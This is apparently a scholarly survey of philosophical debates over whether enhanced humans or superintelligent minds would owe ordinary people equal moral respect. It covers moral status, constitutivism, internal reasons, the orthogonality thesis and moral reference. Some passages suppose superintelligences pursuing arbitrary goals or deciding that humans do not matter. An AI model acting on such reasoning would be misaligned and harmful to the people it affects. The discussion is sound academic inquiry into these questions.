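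Even if Mara does outrank Tom, the size of the gap matters. Agar reports a suggestion from Douglas that a small difference in status might count only in emergencies. On McMahan's figures, someone could kill Tom to save 900 supra-persons, but killing him to save five would still be wrong. Agar expects a larger gap, because the known gaps in status are large and by analogy with a language school, where neighbouring classes get very different lessons. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends the opposite view, that crossing a threshold changes moral status only moderately. Hauskeller's view would also require anyone who wants to use Tom to say which of Mara's capacities makes that permissible, though none of them changes what Tom loses if he dies.

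The last step assumes that post-persons never abuse their power. They sacrifice mere persons only when morality permits it, so the victims have no legitimate complaint against them. Agar thinks the victims still have one against whoever created post-persons, just as people who lose their homes to climate change can complain about earlier emissions even if governments now share out the remaining land fairly. He also doubts that post-persons would compensate us, since monkeys suffer in research on Parkinson's disease, yet no hospital would treat a monkey with the disease ahead of a human patient.

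In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013), Persson grants Agar's claim that a higher moral status is possible but disputes that its consequences would be so bad. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), he argues that there can be no moral objection to sacrifices that morality requires, and that creating post-persons would be good, other things being equal. Agar answers that justice puts the worst off first, and that in a mixed society they would probably be mere persons. Hauskeller also denies that creating post-persons would be wrong, even if they did have a higher status. Agar's reasoning seems to imply that it would have been wrong to deliberately breed humans from apes, because humans now use other primates for their own benefit. Agar could accept this implication. He could instead say that apes have no claims of justice, but then he would need to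 explain why post-persons couldn't say the same about us.

### Unequal immunity

Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, calls this worry the "inequality of immunity problem". If post-persons exist, it will be harder to justify harming them than harming mere persons. Terrill argues that people who base respect on sophisticated cognitive capacities have to accept this. If there is only one top status, post-persons will have it and Tom will drop to the partial status that animals now have. But Terrill defines post-persons as having a higher status than mere persons, so his argument doesn't establish whether Mara is one. Buchanan could agree with everything Terrill says about post-persons and still deny that enhancement would produce any.

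Douglas accepts that enhancement might reduce ordinary humans' immunity to permissible harm, but argues that it need not make the overall distribution of immunity worse. Humans already have far more immunity than monkeys, and perhaps it is no more unfair for Mara to have more than Tom. Tom would still have lost some of his immunity.

Terrill suggests strengthening the protections for beings of lower status now, so that they are in place if we ever need them. He cites Mary Anne Warren's principle against cruelty, which forbids killing or hurting sentient beings unless there is no other feasible way to further the goals of beings with a higher status. Her principle would not save Tom if his brain were the only source of a cure. For the proposal to work, the protections would have to forbid some harms even when higher-status beings can't get the benefits any other way. We would then have to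 give up some benefits we now get from animals.

Mara might gain an advantage over Tom by copying herself, even if her status doesn't rise. Suppose again that someone may kill one innocent person to save a thousand others. If Mara makes 999 copies of herself and a murderer threatens them all, it may be permissible to kill Tom to save the thousand, even though they were all one person last week. Schwitzgebel thinks a mind that splits and merges might count as one person for some purposes and get greater consideration for other purposes, which he describes as a partly superhuman moral standing. Similarly, he suggests that the interests of one huge mind with many overlapping parts might deserve much more weight than one human's, even though nobody can divide that mind into a definite number of people.

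### Would Tom keep his freedom?

Tom could keep equal status and still lose control of his life. When a family takes over the finances of a grandmother with dementia, it is usually because they think she can no longer protect her own interests, not because they think she counts for less. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argues that enhanced people could apply the same reasoning to the rest of us.

*Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes the central passages from Wikler. Wikler observes that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities can manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. The authorities then take away some of their rights to protect them. Wikler asks whether people with engineered intelligence would be entitled to do the same to everyone else, presumably for humanitarian reasons,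 and answers that they would.

Suppose Mara's neighbours rewrite the town's contracts so that Tom has to read ten thousand pages in an afternoon to rent a flat. He signs several contracts that ruin him, and the town appoints a guardian to sign for him. Tom is as intelligent as he ever was, but he no longer meets the level of competence the town requires. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version of the problem. Adults exclude children from voting and run institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Enhanced minds might claim a similar right to set up political arrangements too sophisticated for ordinary adults.

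Holding the standard of competence fixed is one way to block Wikler's inference. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) uses classical liberalism to argue that enhanced people may not restrict the liberties of ordinary people in the way competent people now restrict those of the incompetent. If competence means being able to understand one's situation well enough to choose for reasons, Tom arguably remains competent however clever his neighbours become.

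But Tom may not understand his situation once it includes those contracts, and then a fixed standard may not protect him. If the town lets him sign anyway, he keeps a right that he can't use well. To make the right worth having, Mara's neighbours would have to keep some contracts and institutions simple enough for him, and they would lose whatever the more complicated ones would have given them. If Tom can demand this, then people whom today's cities make incompetent can demand it of us, and societies that rely on guardians would have to simplify their forms and procedures instead. Hanson asks paternalists who think their superior minds justify ruling others' lives whether they would accept the rule of future people with greatly enhanced minds.

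### What Mara owes Tom and what she thinks she owes him

David DeGrazia argues that post-persons would have as much reason to believe they outrank us as we have to believe we outrank animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this argument presupposes Buchanan's moral equality assumption is false. If the assumption is true, Mara wrongs Tom by experimenting on him even if she sincerely believes his status permits it. In the slave-owning societies that *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* discusses, most ordinary members would have denied that all adults had equal status, and they were mistaken about what they owed the people they enslaved.

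Agar could reply that Tom should defer to Mara because she, unlike the slave owners, really is better at moral reasoning than the people she judges. But Mara gets a cure out of her claim, while the mathematician gets nothing out of saying that 0.999... equals 1. Agar asks us to defer only to sincere minds, but people can sincerely believe what suits them. Tom is no more neutral than Mara. McMahan says that the view that there is just one high threshold, with humans above it and animals below, looks "suspiciously like a product of self-interest".

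Suppose there is one place left in a lifeboat, and either Mara, who is enhanced, or Tom, who is not, can have it. Neither can be sure whether Mara has the same moral status as Tom or a higher one. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* offers an argument for saving Mara. Saving her is permissible either way, but saving Tom would be wrong if she outranks him. This argument works only if there is no chance that Tom outranks Mara. *Weak transhumanism* mentions a suggestion by J. Gray (2020) that radical enhancement could lower moral status. If we take that possibility seriously, saving Mara might also be wrong, so we would have to compare how likely and how serious each wrong would be.

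Agar assumes that post-persons treat us exactly as we deserve, but Tom could not count on Mara to do so. She might owe him full protection and not realize it, or realize it and not care. She might also owe him less than he hopes and protect him anyway because she is fond of him. A proof that Buchanan is right would settle what she owes him, but it would keep him safe only if she accepted it and acted on it.

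## Do moral reasons bind every mind that can reason?

Some philosophers think that any mind that can reason is committed to morality, much as any mind that can count is committed to two and two making four. If they are right, enhancement could change Mara's emotions, concepts and friendships without ending her obligations to Tom.

An argument of this kind might show that the norm against killing Tom for a cure binds Mara, that she would recognise that it does, or that she would act on it. Philosophers argue mostly about whether the norm binds her, but Tom cares more about what she will do.

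### Obligations that come with being an agent

Kant held that the moral law applies to all rational beings, not just to humans. Its commands are categorical, meaning they apply to you whatever you want. "Leave now if you want to catch the train" no longer applies once you stop wanting to catch it, but "don't kill Tom" still applies to Mara even if she stops liking him. *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) explains that, for Kant, knowing that an action is right is enough to give me a reason to do it. On this view, Mara's new emotions don't change her moral reasons, because those reasons never came from her old emotions.

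Christine Korsgaard tries to show why a rational being has to accept this. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly as follows:

1. A mind that can reflect on its desires has to decide whether a desire gives it a reason to act.
2. It decides by consulting some idea of who it is. Mara helps Tom move house because she is his friend.
3. Mara could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reasons left.
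4. She needs an identity only because she is a reflective being who needs reasons. So if she values any of her identities, she must also value being that sort of being.
5. Reasons are public, so she must value the same thing in others, including Tom.

This is a form of constitutivism, the view that moral norms follow from what being an agent is. Ferrero (2009) explains its appeal in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*. If a mind that systematically ignored these norms would cease to be an agent, and we can't help being agents, then the norms bind us unconditionally. None of the five steps mentions anything peculiar to humans, and Mara would still have to decide which of her desires to act on if she thought a thousand times faster.

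The step from Mara to Tom is the hardest to defend. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks Korsgaard may have given the best defence of the Kantian view, but he cites Allan Gibbard's reply that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering in the world as possible. This Caligula might value his own power to reflect and see no reason to value anyone else's. Korsgaard would answer that when a victim shouts "stop", Caligula can't hear it as mere noise, because he understands that the victim is giving him a reason. But Caligula can understand that it is a reason for the victim and still give it no weight.

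### "Why should I be an agent?"

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that even if Korsgaard's derivation works, it leaves open whether we have a reason to be agents. The rules of chess require you to move your bishop diagonally, but they bind you only if you have a reason to play chess. Enoch imagines someone who treats agency the same way. When told that she can't count as an agent unless she accepts certain norms, she replies that she is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aims that agency requires. To answer her, we would need a reason to be an agent, and we can't get that reason from the norms of agency.

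Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, an agent doesn't have to play chess, but doing anything on purpose, including playing chess, requires being an agent. Second, you can stop playing chess while you consider whether it is worth playing, but you can't stop being an agent while you consider whether agency is worth having, because weighing reasons is an exercise of agency. Even someone who decides to end her own agency, by falling asleep or by suicide, has weighed reasons and has to act on her decision. So a shmagent who argues with us is already exercising the agency she claims not to care about.

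This is a good reply to anyone who raises Enoch's question in conversation, but it is less clear whether it explains why the norms have authority. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day can't escape the game, but he may still wonder whether he has any reason to play it well.

Ferrero also accepts that there can be beings who are completely indifferent to agency, though they can't argue with us about it. A successor mind might pursue its goals very effectively without ever asking for a reason or giving one, and constitutivism would not bind it. Ferrero doesn't try to derive any particular norm from agency either. If agency requires only taking the means to your ends, then Mara would meet that requirement by killing Tom to get a cure she wants.

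### Reasons that hold whatever anyone wants

The realist Derek Parfit thinks we can see that some things matter without deriving reasons from agency. *Does Anything Matter* describes his comparison with arithmetic: we can see that we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we now care about it, just as we can grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. He thinks we can also have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent other people's agony. If enhancement left Mara unconcerned about being tortured next year, Parfit would say that she still had a reason to avoid it and was failing to respond to that reason.

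In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel tries to derive concern for others from prudence. If I will have toothache next week, I have a reason to see the dentist now, even though nothing hurts yet. So pain can matter without being present, and Nagel thinks it can also matter without being mine. The standard objection is that I get compensated later for what I sacrifice for my future self, but not for what I sacrifice for you. In support of the objection, Petersen quotes Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, who thought common sense takes the distinction between one individual and another to be "real and fundamental". That is easier to believe about Tom than about Mara, because once she has copied herself and merged with strangers, there may be no fact about who gets compensated.

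If moral truths resemble arithmetic, better minds should be better at seeing them. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's 2010 article, likewise concludes that if Kant was right about reason and Hume was wrong, a more rational machine will have better values, although we will have less control over them.

However, ethics differs from arithmetic. Mistakes in arithmetic lead to practical failures, such as bridges that fall down, so we can expect any highly capable mind to avoid them. But a mind that is wrong about whether Tom's agony matters need not fail at anything it is trying to do. Even if Parfit is right that the reason exists, enhanced minds could have nothing that leads them to notice it.

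The comparison also assumes that Mara and Tom mean the same thing by "good". If they don't, they may not be disagreeing. But in a reply to Sharon Street, Timothy Williamson doubts that a difference in meaning would stop both from stating mind-independent truths. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses his reply.

### The man who did not care about Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows he will be the one who suffers. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational. If Parfit is right, someone can be mistaken in what he ultimately wants without being wrong about any facts.

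Street, whose constructivism makes reasons relative to the agent, defends what she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", who reason faultlessly from values the rest of us find absurd. She asks what life would be like for Parfit's man to decide whether he could be one of them. Suppose a woman called Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. She also has to outwit her Tuesday self, who will know every detail of the plan. Hortense seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, agrees that a sudden change in her basic preferences at midnight complicates the example.

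Street then describes a creature that is coherent. It evolved to undergo a psychological transformation every seven days, so that on Tuesdays it still feels pain but, like the Buddha, doesn't mind it. Petersen accepts that such a creature could coherently be indifferent to future Tuesdays. But he thinks it is always avoiding the distress that pain normally causes, which is absent on Tuesdays, rather than avoiding pain itself on every other day. The more coherent Street makes the creature, the less absurd its values look, which gives Parfit's view some support.

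We can't make Caligula look reasonable in a similar way. Street thinks Caligula has reason to torture people, and a realist thinks he has reason to stop. They can agree about everything in his mind, including that he has made no error of fact or logic and that his victims' pain delights him. So we can't use the case to decide between them without relying on our own judgment about whether he is ignoring a reason. Both should also predict that explaining morality to him won't make him stop.

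### Reasons that Mara could reach from her own motives

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams gives a general argument against the kind of reason that a realist thinks Caligula is ignoring. Each of us has a set of motivations, including desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. Williams holds that we have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from that set could motivate us to do it.

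This is less permissive than it sounds. Someone who wants a gin and tonic, and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. People can also have reasons they don't know about. But if you don't care about something, and no sound deliberation would lead you to care, you have no reason to pursue it, even if you need it.

Williams takes an example from Henry James in which Owen Wingrave's family tell him that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. The reason his family think he has is therefore what Williams calls an external reason. Williams objects that any reason must be able to explain what someone does. This one can't by itself explain anything Owen does, because he is supposed to have it even if it doesn't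 motivate him. It could explain his enlisting only if he came to believe in it and so acquired a new motive. For his family to be right, he would have to acquire that motive by deliberating correctly, not by giving in to pressure. But he has no existing motive from which such deliberation could start, and if he had one, the reason would have been internal all along. Williams finds it very plausible that all claims about external reasons are false.

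Parfit would reject the assumption that deliberation has to start from an existing motive. Nobody needs a prior desire to see that 1 + 1 = 2, and he thinks we see in the same way that agony gives us reasons. Williams would ask what Owen believes when he comes to believe that he has a reason to enlist. If he believes that he would be motivated to enlist if he deliberated rationally, we still have to settle whether that deliberation must start from a motive he already has.

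If Williams is right, Mara's reason to spare Tom depends on which of her motivations survive enhancement. She may still be fond of him, or want to be someone who is loyal to old friends. If she has no such motivation, Tom is in the same position as Owen's family when he protests that she has a reason not to kill him. We could still say that she ought to spare him, since Williams does not assume that "ought" and "has a reason to" are equivalent. But an "ought" that gave her no reason would not bind her in the sense at issue.

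Enhancement might also give Mara new reasons on Williams's view. He counts imagination as part of deliberation, because picturing an outcome more concretely can create a desire or destroy one. Mara might be able to imagine Tom's last hour from his point of view in more detail than any human could. If that would move her to spare him, she may already have a reason to do so. But a more powerful imagination would be just as useful to a sadist, so it wouldn't necessarily give her a reason to spare him.

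### Can a very intelligent mind want anything?

Even if Parfit is right about what reasons there are, intelligence might not make a mind follow them. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* for the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a mind pursues for its own sake. An immensely intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks this surprises us because we judge by the range of human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us to have vastly different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

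Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends. That skill is useful whatever the ends are. He allows some exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis is compatible with moral realism, and he doesn't claim otherwise. There might be objective moral facts, and they might even motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a mind could still plan superbly without being able to understand them. The sand-counting machine is therefore no evidence that agony doesn't matter. To conclude that the machine has no moral reasons, we would have to add something like Williams's claim that a mind's reasons depend on its motives.

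*The Domain of Orthogonality* replies that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, they rule out much of the range of combinations that Bostrom thinks possible. Whether they do depends on what it takes to grasp one. If skill at prediction is enough, no superb predictor could be indifferent to Tom's agony. But a torturer may predict very accurately what will hurt, and it seems strange to say that predicting it better would make him stop. If grasping a moral truth also takes some capacity to care, a mind could have any amount of Bostrom's kind of intelligence and never grasp it.

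Realism doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Even if Mara has a conclusive reason to spare Tom, she might fail to notice it, or notice it and feel nothing. Bostrom adds that a strong enough desire could override moral beliefs even if they can motivate by themselves. So realists can expect enhanced minds to behave terribly without contradicting themselves.

None of this makes it likely that Mara will end up counting sand, because the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and Mara starts out with human motives. Bostrom thinks a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep some of that person's motivations even after becoming superintelligent, though he warns that the copying or the later enhancement could easily corrupt them.

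### Minds that have to work out what they want

Petersen thinks Bostrom draws too sharp a line between intelligence and final goals. Suppose someone builds a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Do staples count? Do paperclips count if they are only 20 nanometres long, or if nobody is left to use them because the machine has turned everyone into paperclips? The programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

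It is hard to see how a mind could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal. If it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". Yet people do seem to learn final goals. Scrooge, for example, comes to value cheer over money, and we think his values have changed for the better. Petersen suggests that the standard is coherence, which means fitting beliefs and goals together so that they support one another. Coherence can guide a mind's reasoning, but he thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself.

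He then argues that this kind of reasoning tends towards ethics. A mind that plans ahead needs its goals to fit with those of its future selves, or it will end up like Hortense. If it can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so it has to consider its descendants' goals too. It will likewise see itself as a descendant of whoever made it. A paperclip machine would work out why its makers wanted paperclips and would make useful ones. Even if its maker was a mad scientist taking revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, her goals came partly from other people, and the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and theirs. Petersen thinks it is plausible that forming your goals by reconciling them with everyone else's is simply what ethical reasoning is.

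Mara fits this description fairly well. She has copies, and she has to work out what keeping faith with a friend means for a mind that can merge. But it is hard to see why she should adopt the goals of the people who shaped her. Knowing that her great-grandmother wanted all her descendants to stay on the family farm may help Mara understand her own attachment to the countryside, but it doesn't incline her to take up farming. A mind can be coherent either by discarding a goal that doesn't fit or by making room for it.

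Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, partly because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. He also admits that it may not apply to simple goals. If the programmers specified the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip exactly, the machine might have nothing left to learn. Street could accept the whole argument, because even where it works, it predicts how superintelligences will behave without showing that they would be ignoring a reason if they behaved otherwise.

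### Correct values might not favour us

In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), the philosopher Tim Mulgan asks whether vastly superior minds would "treasure, tolerate, ignore, or eradicate us". On his reading of Kant, the desires of rational agents ultimately converge. He grants that a machine could be extremely good at getting what it wants without having conscious goals or plans, and that Kant's view would not apply to it. But he thinks a mind can reliably look after humans only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and relationships that can go badly. Such a mind would have to be a rational agent, so Kant's view would apply to it, and we might have the least control over the values of the minds we most want to be friendly.

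One reader objected that Kant's principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If that is right, rational beings could all obey it and still want different things.

Mulgan suggests a route to convergence that doesn't depend on Kant's principle. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with almost any goal. Superior minds trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this might lead them to abandon their earlier desires. Mulgan offers no evidence that such a purpose exists. He says only that we can't be confident there isn't one until we understand the universe ourselves.

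Minds that converged on the correct values might not treat us well. Mulgan calls the assumption that they would "illicitly anthropocentric", since the God they discovered might be one to whom humans are irrelevant. Minds we had designed to be friendly might conclude that we don't matter and reluctantly set us aside. Making them rational enough to be reliable friends could leave us worse off than if we had never tried.

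If Parfit is right about agony, a better grasp of reasons is unlikely to show Mara that Tom's suffering doesn't matter. But a reason to prevent suffering is not by itself a reason to keep someone alive, and she could get her cure by killing him painlessly in his sleep.

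## Would an enhanced mind mean the same thing by "right"?

Suppose the enhanced Mara says it would be right to kill Tom in his sleep for the sake of the cure, and Tom says it would be wrong. If they mean the same thing by "right", they contradict each other and at least one of them is mistaken. But if Mara's "right" no longer refers to what Tom's does, she hasn't denied anything he believes. Similarly, two people can argue about whether there is a bank near the church and both be correct, if one is thinking of money and the other of the river.

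This affects how much weight Tom should give Mara's opinion. Agar's advice to defer to better reasoners makes sense only if Mara is answering the same question as Tom. If she means something different by "right", her verdict is not evidence against his, even if she reasons better than he does.

### How "water" gets its meaning

People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H2O. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different chemical that seems much the same. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen reports the usual verdict that our word "water" refers to H2O and theirs refers to XYZ, even though people on both planets use the word in nearly the same way. The causal theory of reference explains this verdict. Our word refers to H2O because our use of it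 responds to H2O.

Philosophers commonly treat "water" as a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. "Tom's favourite drink" is not rigid, because it refers to tea but might have referred to coffee if Tom had different tastes. Because "water" is rigid, if our lakes had been full of XYZ, they would not have contained water, although people living beside them might have called it "water".

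If "right" is rigid too, Tom can say that even if everyone comes to approve of killing people for cures and calls it "right", it won't be right in the sense the word has now. But this only settles what Tom's word refers to when he talks about the future. People in the future could still use the same word for something else.

Richard Boyd thinks that moral words refer in much the same way as "water" does. He is a naturalist, a moral realist who takes moral facts to be part of the natural world. On his view, "good" refers to the property that causally regulates our use of the word. Roughly, the property affects us in ways that tend to make our statements about what is good more accurate over time. Suppose people call a harsh law good, the law makes them miserable, and the misery eventually leads them to stop calling it good. If this keeps happening, something like human well-being may be regulating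 the word, whether or not anyone has a theory of it. Boyd can then say that people who defended slavery were talking about the same property as we are and were mistaken about it.

### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment against Boyd's view, which they called Moral Twin Earth. As Väyrynen presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. According to Boyd, a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use.
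2. Imagine a planet whose people use "good" and "right" much as we do. They reason with these words about well-being, usually act on their judgments, and treat those judgments as especially important.
3. People on Earth, let's suppose, call an option good when it maximises overall happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth call it good when they could will it as a universal law. So different properties regulate the two communities' words.
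4. Boyd's view then implies that the words refer to different properties. If an Earthling calls it good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling calls it not good, both can be correct.
5. But it seems clear that they disagree about one and the same thing.
6. So Boyd's view of reference is false, and any realism that relies on it fails too.

The argument targets naturalist realism and isn't meant to show that there are no moral truths. Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, report that Horgan and Timmons think the same strategy works against virtually any version of naturalist realism. One version analyses moral words by their roles, so that "right" refers to whatever best fits the role of rightness in the moral outlook that humans share. Horgan and Timmons call this "objectionably human-centered", because a non-human population with a different outlook would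 then have no moral concepts at all. Elliott and Isserow reject the charge. If the charge were correct, Mara's enhanced friends could lose the ability to think about morality just because their shared outlook had drifted away from ours.

Not everyone trusts the intuition in step 5. Elliott and Isserow share it but think it depends partly on how similar the two communities are. If the other community called an act "right" only when it gave them a good cardiovascular workout, we would be tempted to conclude that they were talking about exercise. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example is underdescribed and loses its force once someone fills in the details. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuition against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk it.

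Väyrynen considers what happens if both communities keep reasoning. If their views converge, and not by luck, the same property is very likely regulating both words, so Boyd can agree that the words refer to the same thing. If their views still differ even without bias or bad luck, at least one community isn't getting closer to the truth about moral goodness. Perhaps its word plays a different role, or it started with too many false beliefs, or its methods are less reliable. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer clear that the two communities refer to the same property.

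Moral Twin Earth is a poor guide to Mara's case because Horgan and Timmons stipulate that both communities use the same reliable methods equally well, and enhancement has changed Mara's methods. If she and Tom never come to agree, she may have noticed something he missed, or she may be tracking a different property.

Mara's scientific knowledge may not settle which. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) points out that we defer to scientists about what "water" refers to but not about what "right" refers to. We change our views of what is right because our moral theory has changed, and science matters only where that theory treats it as relevant. So Mara could understand brains perfectly and still have no special authority over the word "right". To correct Tom, she would have to be better at ethics than he is.

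### Inheriting a word

The two communities in the thought experiment use their words independently, but Mara inherited hers from her earlier self. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a causal view on which "right" refers to the property people first used it for, as long as each later speaker intended to refer to whatever the previous speaker was referring to. If the enhanced Mara intends to keep talking about the same thing as before, it might seem that she will succeed.

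The intention does matter. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson, 2022) quotes an example from Saul Kripke, who helped develop the causal theory of names. If Kripke hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor when he calls the aardvark. Similarly, if Mara's friends choose "right" as a convenient label for a new concept, they aren't contradicting Tom when they use it.

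But intending to keep a word's reference isn't enough to keep it. Gareth Evans showed this with the name "Madagascar". In Michaelson's simplified version of the story, sailors used the name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from them and meant to use it as they did, but he came to believe that Madagascar was an island. Mapmakers who relied on his book drew a large island called Madagascar off the east coast of Africa. Around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, came across an island in roughly that place and took it for the one on his map. Today the name refers to the island, although nobody in the story meant to change what it referred to. In the real history, Dias's crew first called the island Saint Lawrence, and *Madagascar revisited* (2014) suggests that the decisive shift came in the 16th century.

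The same thing could happen to Mara. Suppose that before her enhancement, fairness between separate people regulates her use of "right". Once she starts merging with other minds, conflict within the group causes her more trouble than unfairness does, and she gradually comes to call an act "right" when it keeps the group in harmony. For a long time she doesn't notice the change, because lying and stealing are both unfair and disruptive. Then the group considers killing Tom, an outsider. Killing him would be unfair but would cause no conflict within the group, so Mara calls it "right", sincerely believing that she means what she always meant by the word.

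Michaelson observes that some events have features that depend on what happens afterwards. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat music, but they might not have been if nobody had followed him. Michaelson thinks that an odd use of a name can also turn out to be a mistake or the start of a new practice, depending on how people use the name afterwards. If moral words work this way, when Mara first calls an unfair but harmonious act "right", it may not yet be settled whether she has made a moral mistake or begun to use a new word. But Michaelson defends the view only for names, and says that someone could accept it for names and reject it for other kinds of words.

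The meanings of moral words may be harder to shift. If you tell a geographer that "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the mainland, she will go on using it for the island and won't think she has been wrong about where Madagascar is. If Tom shows Mara that her word "right" used to follow fairness, she might react like the geographer. Or she might be horrified at what she was about to do, which would be good evidence that she still means what she used to mean. She could also try to protect herself in advance with a value pointer such as "whatever I meant by 'right' on Friday", though the meanings of the words in the pointer might drift too.

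### Two communities with opposed norms

Bostrom (2022), in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, describes a more direct conflict. Community B holds that everybody ought to favour B exclusively, and community G holds the same about G. If they come into contact, each will try to enforce its norm on the other. They also seem to disagree about a fact, because their claims can't both be true.

Bostrom suggests two ways of treating the conflict. If the communities are fairly separate, members of B can say that their own usage determines what their moral words refer to. It is then true both that everybody ought to favour B and that everybody ought* to favour G, where "ought*" is G's concept and is mainly of interest to B's anthropologists. But if the communities are similar and interact a lot, treating their moral words as having different meanings would be inconvenient, so they should say that they really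 do disagree and that at most one of them is correct. The correct view is the one that would prevail after a slight idealisation, such as correcting plain errors of fact. If neither view would prevail, both are wrong.

On this approach, Mara and Tom should treat their argument as a real disagreement for as long as they share a town. If Mara's group moves to another planet and stops communicating with the town, Tom could start treating its word "right" as a foreign word. A realist will find it strange that moving away could turn a real disagreement into a difference in what a word means. It is less strange on Bostrom's view that morality is something groups keep negotiating.

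Bostrom also remarks that a community's usage might occasionally fix some moral terms as rigid designators of timeless facts. The community's language could then change without changing the content of morality, insofar as the community states it in those terms. If Tom's town has fixed "wrong" in this way, no later change in how people talk will make it false that killing him is wrong in the town's sense. But Mara's group could fix the same word just as rigidly on a different fact.

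### What could make them disagree?

Reference magnetism is the idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others. A toddler who learns the word "dog" from a few spaniels comes to refer to dogs, not just dogs that live near a post office, partly because dogs form a more natural group. If rightness is natural enough, communities that apply their moral words quite differently might still use them to refer to it.

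Matti Eklund doubts that naturalness has the right kind of importance. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) repeats Eklund's example of two communities that apply the word "tasty" to different foods. One community likes foods that contain a certain chemical element, so its word picks out a more natural property, but we wouldn't conclude that it has better taste. A review of Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* states the general worry that one property could be more fundamental than another and still matter less normatively. Magnetism also might not help Tom. If harmony within a group is a more natural property than fairness, both his word "right" and Mara's may refer to harmony, and he would be the one who is mistaken about what is right.

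Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" by combining assumptions about ethics with radical interpretation, which roughly means assigning to someone's thoughts the contents that make the best sense of her. Suppose Mara feels guilty about acts she calls "wrong" and blames others for them. If wrong acts are what deserve guilt and blame, it makes more sense to interpret her as thinking about wrongness than about disharmony. This explanation would work less well for a mind that no longer felt guilt or blamed people, because an interpreter would have much less evidence to use.

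Another answer relies on the role a word plays. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of normative words from that of other words, such as their part in guiding action. If this role alone fixes reference, Mara and Tom are talking about the same property as long as "right" guides them both in the same way. But it is hard to see how a role could fix reference by itself, since two lodgers can both use "home" for the place they go back to every night and still be referring to different houses.

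R. M. Hare held that moral judgments prescribe actions, apply universally and override other considerations, and he argued from these features of their role to a version of consequentialism. If his argument worked, any enhanced mind that made judgments with all three features would be committed to the same ethics as we are. But Mara might guide her life by judgments with slightly different features, and Hare's argument would give her no reason to make moral judgments instead.

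Elliott and Isserow argue that people can genuinely disagree without meaning the same thing by their words, or even asserting contradictory claims, because disagreement is a matter of the speakers' attitudes. For example, a couple can disagree about whether to go on holiday to the seaside or the mountains, even though "let's go to the seaside" doesn't state a fact. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* combines this kind of answer with realism. It treats moral judgments in general as claims about natural facts but gives an expressivist account of the last "ought" before action, so people whose moral words refer to different things can still be in conflict.

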